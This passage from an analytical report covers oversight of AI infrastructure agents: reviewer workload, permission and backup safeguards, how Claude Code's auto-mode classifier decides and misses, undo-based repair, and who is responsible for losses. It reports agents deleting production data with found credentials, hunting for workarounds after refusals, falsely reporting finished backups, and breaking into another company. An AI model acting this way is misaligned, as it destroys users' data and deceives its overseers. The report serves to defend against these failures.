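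Reverts are an even weaker measure for infrastructure. Reverting the online shop's two-line change would restore the old configuration file but not the lost orders. The team might not bother to revert it, and the revert count would then leave out the worst change of the year.

### When the plan stands in for the work

A reviewer short of time needs something quicker to check than the work itself. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Many treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the result, and did not care what the agent did in between.

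Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit". But another developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system.

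The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, for which a quick check may be sensible. They were also checking their own agents' work, so the study does not show how a second reviewer behaves.

A second reviewer is likely to receive the same plan and test results that already satisfied the first person. If the second reviewer relies on them too, the second check only repeats the first. At the online shop, the agent followed its plan, but the plan was wrong. To catch the error, a second reviewer would have had to look at something the delegating engineer had not, such as the backup settings in the shop's Amazon account.

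### How many changes can one reviewer read?

Suppose a senior engineer receives ten changes a day. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent reviewing, which is 72 minutes a day, or 7.2 minutes per change. Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the book *Making Software*, reports that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of the day, as long as they read less than about 50 lines per ten minutes. At that rate, a change of 35 lines, the median at He and colleagues' company before the target, takes 7 minutes, so the engineer can just keep up.

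If submissions double while the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has on average twice as many changes to check. The changes may also get longer, as they did at one company, where the median length reached 61 lines.

| | Before | Twice as many changes | Twice as many, and longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Lines per change | 35 | 35 | 61 |
| Minutes available for each | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
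| Minutes needed for each | 7 | 7 | 12.2 |
| Minutes needed per day | 70 | 140 | 244 |
| Changes she can read properly | 10 | 10 | about 6 |

In the last column, the engineer needs more than four hours a day for review. If she spends only 72 minutes and keeps to a proper pace, 14 changes are left over each day. After a five-day week, 70 are waiting, which is more than two weeks of reviewing, and more keep arriving. To keep up, she can read faster, approve some changes unread, or let them through without review. Four hours a day is hard to spare, because senior engineers also have their own AI output to correct. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

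Line counts understate the work of reviewing infrastructure changes. At this pace, the engineer would spend 24 seconds on the online shop's two-line change, but finding out what happens to the backups could easily take half an hour. She would have time for that if the team sent her only the riskiest changes. With two a day, she could spend 36 minutes on each.

### When sign-off is worth requiring

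None of these studies tested a second reviewer by planting a dangerous change, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, so it is unknown how many such changes an experienced colleague would catch. The evidence does suggest when sign-off has a fair chance of working.

Sign-off by a senior engineer should be rare. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends extra scrutiny for those flagged as high-risk. Users seem to want something similar. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 mostly very experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A team should decide which changes need sign-off by what they could destroy. A rule based on the author's rank and use of AI would require sign-off when a junior engineer corrects a label but not when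 a senior engineer replaces the production database.

The reviewer should know the system and examine evidence the delegating engineer has not already relied on. For the online shop, that means Terraform's full plan, the backup settings and a test restore.

The senior engineer also needs the power to refuse, which means the change cannot run without her approval and refusing does not count against her. Refusing is harder when the employer rewards teams for the number of changes they merge. If a board or reviewer has never rejected anything, the company can test them, for example by submitting a harmless change with a planted fault.

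Without these conditions, a senior engineer may sign twenty changes a day to a system she has never run, relying on summaries the agent wrote. If one of those changes is a mistake, an investigator can see from her signature whom to ask, but her sign-off did little to prevent it. Whether signing makes her responsible is a separate question.

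## What limits the damage when a reviewer misses the mistake?

A missed mistake does less harm if the system blocks the action, delays it, or keeps a copy of whatever the action destroys. Operations teams used safeguards like these long before AI agents, mostly to protect systems from tired engineers and faulty scripts. The same safeguards work on agents, as long as the agent cannot switch them off.

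### Limiting what a credential can do

Under least privilege, the token that PocketOS's agent found would have allowed only changes to web domains. Railway would have refused the deletion, and the agent's wrong guess about staging would have produced only an error message.

In practice, access tends to grow. For example, an engineer adds a permission for one urgent repair, and nobody removes it. Amazon blames the Kiro outage on a role with broader permissions than expected. Some tasks also need a dangerous permission. The online shop's agent, for instance, cannot replace a database unless it can delete one. A speaker quoted by SiliconANGLE points out that an agent's action can be authorised and still not suit the purpose of the person behind it.

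Short-lived credentials, which expire after, say, an hour, stop an agent from using a token that someone saved in a file months ago. But expiry doesn't protect against mistakes made while the credential is valid, and deleting PocketOS's volume took nine seconds. Amazon also wants agents' permissions to change with the task, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*.

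Many companies also keep staging and production in separate cloud accounts. A staging credential doesn't work in production, so an agent that confuses the two gets an error. This protection fails if the staging files contain a production credential, as at PocketOS, or if the two environments share storage. It also doesn't help when the task is meant to run in production.

Separate accounts also give an agent somewhere to practise. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent first try a procedure in a test account, then write it as a program that other tools can check before it runs in production. In their small trial, which used older models, agents had to replace a virtual machine with one of another type. Three of the four kinds of agent had trouble saving a copy of the old machine, a problem better discovered in a test account than in production. A rehearsal can still mislead if the test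 account has different backup settings or much less data than production.

### Protecting data from deletion

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the cloud provider reject any request to delete an object until someone switches the setting off. Unlike Terraform's `prevent_destroy`, it also blocks requests that bypass Terraform. But an agent that can change a database's settings can usually switch off deletion protection too, and may do so when its delete request is rejected. The permission to switch it off therefore has to belong to a role that the agent cannot use.

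With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the request but keeps the data for a set period, which is now 48 hours at Railway. The service still goes down, and someone has to notice the loss before that period ends. Car rental customers noticed PocketOS's missing bookings the next day, but an archive that people open once a quarter could be permanently deleted before anyone looks.

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete the backup. Neither PocketOS's backups nor DataTalks.Club's automatic snapshots met this condition. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account where production systems can add copies but not delete them.

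Even a well-protected nightly backup can be missing up to 24 hours of orders, and it includes any damage done before it was made. Many companies don't know whether their backups work until they need them. In a theCUBE Research study that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January, only 12% of organisations said they could recover all their data after an attack. The study was about attacks, but restoring data after an agent's mistake requires much the same preparation.

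### Testing a change before everyone depends on it

A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, lists what a command would do without doing it. People can misread the output, but a program can check it and reject any plan that would destroy a database. In the online shop example, such a check would have stopped the upgrade even though the engineer and her colleague had both approved it. It would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its request straight to Railway. A dry run predicts what will happen to objects such as databases, but usually not what will happen to the data inside them.

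Gradual rollout limits the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a few customers first. Software monitors the error rate and automatically restores the old version if errors rise. Suppose the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour and a new version loses half of them. If every customer gets it for 30 minutes, the shop loses 1,500 orders. If 5% of customers get it for ten minutes before the automatic reversal, the shop loses 25.

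The reversal works only for faults that the software measures and that appear quickly. The payment service with the memory fault seemed healthy for about an hour, so it would have passed a ten-minute trial. A team also cannot delete a database for only 5% of its customers as a trial, but it can build the replacement beside the old one, move customers across gradually, and keep the old one until the new one has proved reliable.

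The table applies these safeguards to PocketOS and to the Kiro outage at Amazon. The Kiro column assumes that the unnamed employees' account of the deletion is right.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stops the deletion | Stops it if the task did not require deletion rights |
| Short-lived credentials | Stop it if the token had expired | Probably no effect, since the engineer was working at the time |
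| Separate accounts | Stop it only if no production token is within reach | No effect if the task was in production |
| Deletion protection | Stops it if the token cannot remove the protection | Stops it under the same condition |
| Delayed deletion | Data recoverable for 48 hours | Could shorten the outage |
| Separate backups | Limit the loss to data newer than the last copy | Little effect, as no one reported lost data |
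| Automatic check of a dry run | No effect on a direct request | Stops it if the agent has to use the checked tool |
| Gradual rollout | No effect | Avoids most of the outage if the replacement is built first |

Just one of these measures would have prevented most of the disruption PocketOS had that weekend. Amazon may already have benefited from one. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the outage affected Cost Explorer across the company's whole mainland China partition. AWS partitions have separate accounts and credentials, which may be why the damage went no further.

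### How the classifier in auto mode decides

These safeguards cannot distinguish a sensible deletion from a foolish one if the agent has permission for both. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier intended to make that distinction. Anthropic explained in March how the classifier works, and in the company's August test it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

Most of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read, along with edits to files inside the project. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the results of tool calls because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

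The classifier has to use this material to judge what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data irreversibly, searching for usable credentials, running production deployments and weakening security. Users can add rules and exceptions. The classifier would have had at least two reasons to block an agent like PocketOS's, which used a token it happened to find to delete something nobody had mentioned.

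The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and in it the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. In March, Anthropic measured what each stage contributes, using 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
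|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through more of the actions that should have been stopped. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The miss rate was much higher in an independent test on ambiguous operations tasks.

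In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. This weakness would matter at the online shop, where the engineer had approved a plan to recreate the database. The classifier also wouldn't receive Terraform's warning that the database "must be replaced", because it doesn't see the results of tool calls. It would have to work out from two changed settings that the database was about to be deleted.

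When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, and the user normally isn't asked. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process. An action the classifier wrongly allows doesn't trigger this handover.

Besides its warning about high-stakes infrastructure, Anthropic says that people who already review every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends isolated environments and warns that auto mode's classifier may lack the context to recognise a risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer article on Anthropic's site, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches auto mode off for production work with Terraform and AWS and checks every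 tool call by hand. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use auto mode but block the most dangerous commands, so blocking them doesn't depend on the classifier.

### How much protection do two layers give?

It is tempting to add a human reviewer to the classifier and multiply their miss rates. The August testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. If their errors were independent, both would miss

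0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5% of dangerous commands. The actual figure in the test was 10.4%, because testers did even worse than usual on the commands that the classifier missed.

A person and a classifier can miss the same dangerous commands because some are hard for anyone to recognise. Both may see a harmless-looking `terraform apply`, lack information about the backups, and treat an earlier approval as sufficient. The overlap made little difference in August, because even if the person had missed everything the classifier missed, their joint miss rate could not have exceeded the classifier's 11%.

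Whether the reviewer's and classifier's errors are independent matters much more when the reviewer is careful. Suppose she misses 10% of dangerous commands. Together, she and the classifier would miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but could miss up to 10% if the same commands fool both. A team that assumes independence could therefore get about nine times as many missed commands as it expects.

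Adding a layer that fails for different reasons is better. A backup in a separate account is just as reliable when a command looks harmless. If restoring it fails one time in ten, roughly 1% of the August commands would cause permanent loss (0.104 × 0.1), assuming all of them delete data that the backup covers. The other deletions that got through would still cause an outage while the team restores the data.

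### Do agents behave better when a refusal gives a reason?

A refusal may not stop an agent, because it still has a task to finish. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security told The Register that an agent asked to upgrade a database may decide that deleting it is a valid step, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*. If the agent is refused without explanation, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. If it is told that the deletion would affect production, he says, the results are much better. He recommends including the constraint in the original instruction, phrased as something the agent should do.

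This is plausible, because the model can use the reason to choose its next step. "Permission denied" could mean the agent used the wrong credential, in which case trying another would be sensible. "This database holds live customer orders" makes another attempt at deletion look like a mistake. But Brandwine's claim is based on Amazon's internal experience, and Clubic reports no figures to support it. Anthropic also sends reasons with its refusals and says the agent usually finds an alternative, but it has not published a comparison with refusals that give no reason.

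Every new attempt gives an agent another chance to get past the classifier. If an agent tried three different routes to the same deletion, and the classifier independently missed each with a probability of 11%, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why a refusal that encourages workarounds is dangerous. Giving the agent a credential that cannot delete anything avoids the problem, unless the agent finds another credential.

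### Repairs that an agent can undo

Some researchers try to make an agent's mistakes reversible. The most developed example for cloud operations is the system in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which was built to repair failures without human approval. Two of its four agents detect and diagnose the failure and have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them if they don't help.

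STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of up to 20 commands that it either keeps or reverses as a whole. To decide which, it calculates how bad the system's state *s* is:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments, and *L* is the capacity lost to unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. STRATUS keeps a repair only if μ is no higher after the repair than before it.

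In an example from Chen and colleagues, a failure starts with a severity of 15. The mitigation agent shuts down a program, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, the undo agent restores the earlier state. Each completed repair therefore leaves the system no worse than before, and so does any series of repairs. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

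The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the second assumption by refusing any action it cannot undo or replacing that action with one it can. For example, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that undoing an action perfectly remains difficult, especially when it affects something outside the system.

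The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. The other agents don't see the severities of 24 and 30, but customers would experience them. And μ doesn't count missing data. In the online shop example, the new, empty database accepts connections and the alert clears, so μ would fall and STRATUS would keep the change. Only the rule against irreversible actions could protect the shop.

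Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it solved 9 of 13 problems (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, where the best competing agent solved 46.2%. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed parts, which cleared the artificial faults. They concede that restarting may not fix real, persistent faults.

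The researchers also tested STRATUS with parts removed to see which ones mattered. On the 13 AIOpsLab problems, it solved two when it had only one attempt, three when it could try again without undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it undid each failure first. Thirteen problems is a small set, but the difference is large. Failed repairs apparently left the infrastructure in a state where later repairs rarely worked. The full version averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the best competitor, and may be too slow for a serious outage.

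*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for agent practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. No one has shown that these practices work as well on a live service.

Live systems also lose messages. If an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the connection drops after the charge succeeds but before the confirmation arrives, the agent cannot tell whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in 2,880 pairs of runs, with the confirmation lost in one run of each pair. Agents completed 83.5% of the undisturbed runs. In the cases they could normally complete, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When they simply retried, 53.3% of the trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge.

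An agent that retries after a lost confirmation might create a second server, or undo a change that never happened. In tests by Sah and colleagues, the best remedy was to give each request a unique label, called an idempotency key, so that the server could recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three tasks where the server supported such keys, agents recovered every time without duplicates. The main experiment used two small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

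### Few companies have practised recovering

If an agent's changes cannot be reversed automatically, people have to repair them. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports the results of a theCUBE Research survey that asked 25 technology and security leaders how prepared they were. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. Yet only 4 of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI or an agent, and 11 reported gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across several systems.

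The survey is too small to show how common this is, but it is worrying that these companies rely heavily on human approval, which often fails, and that most have not rehearsed what to do when it does. Krista Case, the analyst who presented the findings, points out that restoring an agent does not undo what it has already done to records and transactions. A team may have to reconstruct the order of events before it can decide what to restore.

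### When the safeguard causes the incident

Automated repair can also cause failures. Boris Tane has proposed that agents should answer alerts first and call a person only when they are stuck, and he has founded a company to pursue the idea. Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software incidents, responds to the proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many problems, but worries about the rare complex failure in which an agent doesn't recognise that it is stuck, tries to repair the system and makes it worse.

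People would then join late. They would have to understand a fault the agents couldn't fix and the effects of everything the agents had tried. They might also have to counteract agents that keep reapplying a failed repair. Hochstein compares this to the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which unexpected behaviour by automated controls contributed to the disaster. He adds that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would consider, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

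Hochstein is making a forecast and cites no operations incident that followed this course. The STRATUS experiment supports part of it, since repeated repairs without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did. His claim about more capable models is more doubtful. They may fail in stranger ways, but they may also fail less often and be better at recognising when to call a person, and he offers no measurements of either.

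A team that puts agents on call can at least limit how many repairs they attempt and give the engineer who takes over from them a single control that revokes all their credentials. She may also need to switch off the automatic reversal, which could undo her emergency fix. She will still have to work out what the agents changed before she can safely change anything herself.

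## Does the engineer who delegated the task remain responsible?

When an agent's mistake gets past both the reviewers and the safeguards, people may disagree about who was responsible only because they use the word differently. A storm can be responsible for a power cut in the sense that it caused it, a manager for a department in the sense of being in charge of it, and a drunk driver for a death in the sense of deserving blame for it.

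### Causing, answering for and deserving blame

A person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and put it right, whether or not one was at fault. Culpability means deserving blame for acting wrongly or carelessly. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or remedy a loss, and a company can be liable even if nobody there behaved badly.

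Suppose an engineer on call restarts a server by following her team's written instructions. The instructions name the wrong server because a colleague updated them in a hurry and skipped the required check, so the restart takes the company's online shop offline for twenty minutes. The engineer caused the outage but did nothing wrong, and the colleague is culpable for skipping the check. The team lead was on holiday, but she is accountable for the service, so she has to explain the outage to the rest of the company and get the instructions corrected.

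If an agent had restarted the server, the colleague and the team lead would be in the same position as before. The engineer who gave the agent the task would be one step further from the outage, and people disagree about how much that step matters.

Identifying who caused a mistake does not settle whether the engineer is responsible for it. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article for IBM, writes that Jer Crane of PocketOS accidentally deleted his company's production database, then adds, "Or, more precisely, his AI agent did." Both descriptions are defensible. The deletion also depended on a model from Anthropic, a coding tool from Cursor and an interface from Railway, but that does not show which of these companies was careless.

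### What engineers and companies have argued

Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security doubts that people can review agents' actions reliably, but he still wants a person to answer for the results. In June 2026 he called Amazon's approach "accountability end to end". As The Next Web paraphrases him, whoever deployed an agent must answer for an outage caused by a script the agent wrote and ran. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so a log records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric", not that Eric did it. The company wants this to make people think about how they deploy agents without making people afraid to use them.

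These two views are compatible. An engineer may have stopped paying attention by the hundredth permission prompt, but she sets up the agent before it starts, when she has time to think. If she knows she will have to explain any outage, she has a reason to limit the agent's access during setup. This is the best argument for Brandwine's position, and it does not depend on her watching every command.

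It is less clear who "deployed" the agent. At a start-up, one person may choose the product, configure its access and type the instruction. At a company of Amazon's size, three people in different departments could do these things. Last Week in AWS mockingly paraphrased Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage as saying that the human shouldn't have given the instruction or had permission to give it. Engineers at large companies often don't set their own permissions, so the complaint about permission may apply to someone else.

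Crane blames the loss of his data on "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. His argument is strongest on what each side could know, because Railway knew that a token created for managing web domains could also delete volumes, while Crane says he did not. Railway could also fix the problem for all its customers at once, and it later did.

Many developers had little sympathy. When someone posted the opening of Crane's text on a forum for FreeBSD users, one reader asked who would give an agent enough control to delete vital data and all its backups. Another listed AI with hammers and chainsaws as a tool whose output the user has to control. The serious argument behind these replies is that if a tool is able to delete the only copy of the production data, an agent, a script or a tired employee will eventually delete it. The owner of the data allowed that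 access and so can't blame the tool.

This argument works well for backups. PocketOS's most recent separate copy was three months old, which would have been dangerous even if the company had never used AI. The argument works less well for the other causes, because Railway built the interface and decided what the token allowed. "Don't blame the tool" rules out blaming the agent, but it leaves room to criticize a tool's maker, just as the maker of a chainsaw with a faulty brake is open to criticism even if the user was also careless.

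IBM's *AI decision-making* revisits one of the company's 1979 training manuals, which said "A computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, takes a similar view in IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*: "The only accountable entity is the human being".

Companies still have to decide which human being is responsible. Rossi was talking about her own use of chatbots, where one person writes the prompt, checks the answer and publishes the result. When several people share that work, her rule could apply to whoever clicked "Allow" last. According to The Next Web, IBM itself has warned that a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering" and called instead for human accountability at every stage of AI development. A company can have an employee approve a stream of prompts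 that nobody could judge properly, then cite her approval when one goes wrong, which makes a fault in the design look like her mistake.

When people move from approving agents' actions to watching them, IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* holds accountable whoever signs off on using the agents and any automated system that governs them. At a large company, that is more likely to be an executive than the engineer on call. IBM and Brandwine agree that a human must answer for the agent, but they could hold different people responsible for the same outage.

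### Can the responsibility disappear?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. His paper, *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, whose behavior the manufacturer specifies. If a machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible, and if the operator misuses it, the operator is. This is fair because each has control over their part. Such control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

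Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Nobody can read the rules a neural network has learned the way a programmer can read rules they wrote. A machine that keeps learning in use may also acquire behaviour its manufacturer never tested. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be responsible. Society has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no one is rightly to blame.

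Most language models don't keep learning from the tasks engineers give them, so today's agents differ somewhat from the learning machines Matthias described. His point about prediction still applies, because an engineer can't tell from an instruction which commands the agent will run.

An engineer doesn't need to predict the exact command an agent will run to be responsible for the risk. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. Operations work is also an easier case than many that worry philosophers, because credentials limit what an agent can do, and the engineer can list what its role allows even if she has no idea what it will do next.

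Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a related criticism of the word "autonomous". Engineers use it to describe a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant use it to describe a being that can adopt moral principles of its own. They argue that confusing the two meanings makes "the agent acted autonomously" sound like a complete explanation, even though one person defined the permissions, another designed the training, and another authorised the deployment. In their view, an agent's decision to delete a production environment can always be traced back to human choices like these.

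Medsker and Virmani do not think this makes it easy to find someone responsible, because each person controlled only one part of the chain. They call this problem distributed causation. At PocketOS, every company involved could truthfully say that its own part would have been harmless without the others.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to tell when such a chain leaves someone responsible. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, and it sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. An agent that destroys a database its user wants to keep fails this condition. The tracing condition concerns people. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must

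1. understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
2. understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

The condition allows for responsibility that begins before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still hold him responsible for the crash because he could control his decision to drink and drive. Similarly, an engineer who can't stop a deletion within nine seconds may be responsible for the access she granted an hour earlier.

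Tracing gives different results for the incidents. Alexey Grigorev at DataTalks.Club teaches Terraform, knew the agent could run `terraform destroy`, and accepted afterwards that this was his responsibility, so both parts of the condition hold. At PocketOS, Crane knew he was running an agent but says he didn't know what the token could do. Railway knew what the token could do but not that an agent would find it in a file. Perhaps no one had all the relevant knowledge at the time. But the condition also covers people who were in a position to understand, and Crane could have asked Railway about the token or tested it on a volume he didn't need.

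If no one meets the condition, someone may still be culpable for allowing a system that nobody understood to run in production. The condition is therefore more useful before an incident than after it. A company can ask who understands both the agent and the infrastructure it can reach, and whether that person knows they will have to answer for the result. An executive who signs off without ever having seen the agent's permissions meets only the second part of the condition.

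### Blaming the nearest person

Companies can try to close the responsibility gap by always keeping a person in the loop, but Porter, Ryan and colleagues point out that this can shift the problem to the nearest human operator. In her 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

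One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and they received much of the blame. An engineer is in a similar position when an agent reports success because a tool accepted its command.

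Elish's concept describes misplaced blame, so it doesn't apply to every operator who is blamed. Grigorev blamed himself, and he had plenty of control. The Kiro outage is harder to judge because Amazon hasn't said who configured the role. If another team assigned it and the engineer had no easy way to see what it allowed, calling the outage "user error" blames the wrong person.

Organisations can benefit from unclear responsibility. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) argues that people can obscure their own moral responsibility by inserting a technology into their decisions, and that this is wrong in itself, apart from any harm the decision does. A manager who answers complaints with "the system decided" is laundering agency. In what IBM calls liability laundering, an organisation blames a person to hide the faults of a badly designed system. A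 company could do both, by crediting the agent's autonomy in its advertising and blaming the user after an outage.

The other term, humanwashing, comes from Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), who compare it to the greenwashing of polluting products. In *Humanwashing*, they object to the phrase "human in the loop" because companies use it to suggest safety without explaining what the human does or achieves.

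Naming one owner for each agent, as much management advice recommends, might make this worse. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes Amit Shah, chief executive of the AI company Instalily.ai, as saying that calling an agent an autonomous decision maker enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The article argues that naming a single owner could also shift blame onto an employee who signed off on a system they didn't design and had little power to stop. It cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions. None of them worked in operations, but an engineer who has to explain to angry customers why an agent deleted something is doing much the same job.

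In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that a person in the loop can't overcome poor design and proposes shifting liability to the people outside the loop. That is sensible where the person in the loop is powerless, but a law that treated everyone in the loop as powerless would also excuse an engineer who switched off the checks herself.

### Three engineers

Philosophers since Aristotle have connected blame with two conditions, which can help us tell a careless engineer from a scapegoat. The first is control, meaning the engineer had a realistic chance to prevent the harm, whether by limiting access, changing the instruction, stopping the agent or declining to delegate. The second is foreseeability, meaning a reasonable engineer in her position would have expected harm of this kind.

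The words "of this kind" matter because they make the engineer's culpability depend on the kind of harm she could foresee, rather than on whether she predicted the exact command. Otherwise she would hardly ever be culpable, and the less she understood the agent, the safer from blame she would be. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, warns that an AI system's autonomy can shield its user, deployer and developer because it obscures what they could foresee and what they intended.

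An engineer wants to know why a nightly sales report has become slow. The task requires only read access, but a read-only role takes ten minutes to request, so she runs an AI agent under her own administrator role. The agent decides that an old-looking table is slowing the report and deletes it, along with the customer refund records it held.

She had full control, since ten minutes of paperwork would have prevented the loss. She could not have guessed which table the agent would delete, but by 2026 an engineer should know that an agent with administrator rights may delete something it shouldn't. She is culpable. The vendor may be culpable too, for example if it advertised a safeguard that didn't work. The vendor's carelessness wouldn't reduce her blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided.

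Suppose a colleague took the same shortcut of running an agent with administrator rights, but his agent found the cause of the problem without deleting anything. He was just as careless, but nobody will ask him to explain himself. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s. An employer that punishes only the engineer whose table was deleted is largely punishing bad luck. To discourage the shortcut, it should look for everyone who takes it.

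**Misled despite following the rules.** Another engineer has to move a customer database to new storage. She gives the agent the narrow, temporary role her company prescribes, reads the plan, rehearses it in staging and has a colleague review it. The procedure requires a backup in a separate account before the agent may delete the old storage. The agent reports that it has made and verified one, but the copy stopped halfway. When the agent deletes the old storage, a tenth of the records are lost.

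We should judge the engineer by whether a reasonable engineer would have checked the agent's claim that the copy was complete. A critic could object that she should have checked it herself because agents often claim to have finished work that is incomplete, as many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported. But if knowing that agents make mistakes were enough for blame, everyone who used one would be culpable for every mistake it made. If the copy of a large database had finished in three seconds, she would have had good reason to check, and following the procedure would be a poor excuse. Without such a sign, it was reasonable to follow the procedure her company had told her was enough.

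Whoever wrote the procedure is harder to excuse, because they had weeks rather than minutes to consider the decision to accept an agent's own report as proof of a backup. If agents' false reports were already well known, that person was careless. If everyone involved had good reason to trust the check, nobody is culpable, and Matthias's gap exists here. But the gap is only in culpability, because the company can still name someone to explain the loss and repair it.

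A third engineer works for a company that requires everyone to use an agent for routine upgrades and counts how many each person completes. Another team controls the agent's permissions, and she can't restrict them. In March she reports in writing that the agent is able to delete production databases, and her manager promises to look into it next quarter. In May the agent deletes one before she can stop it.

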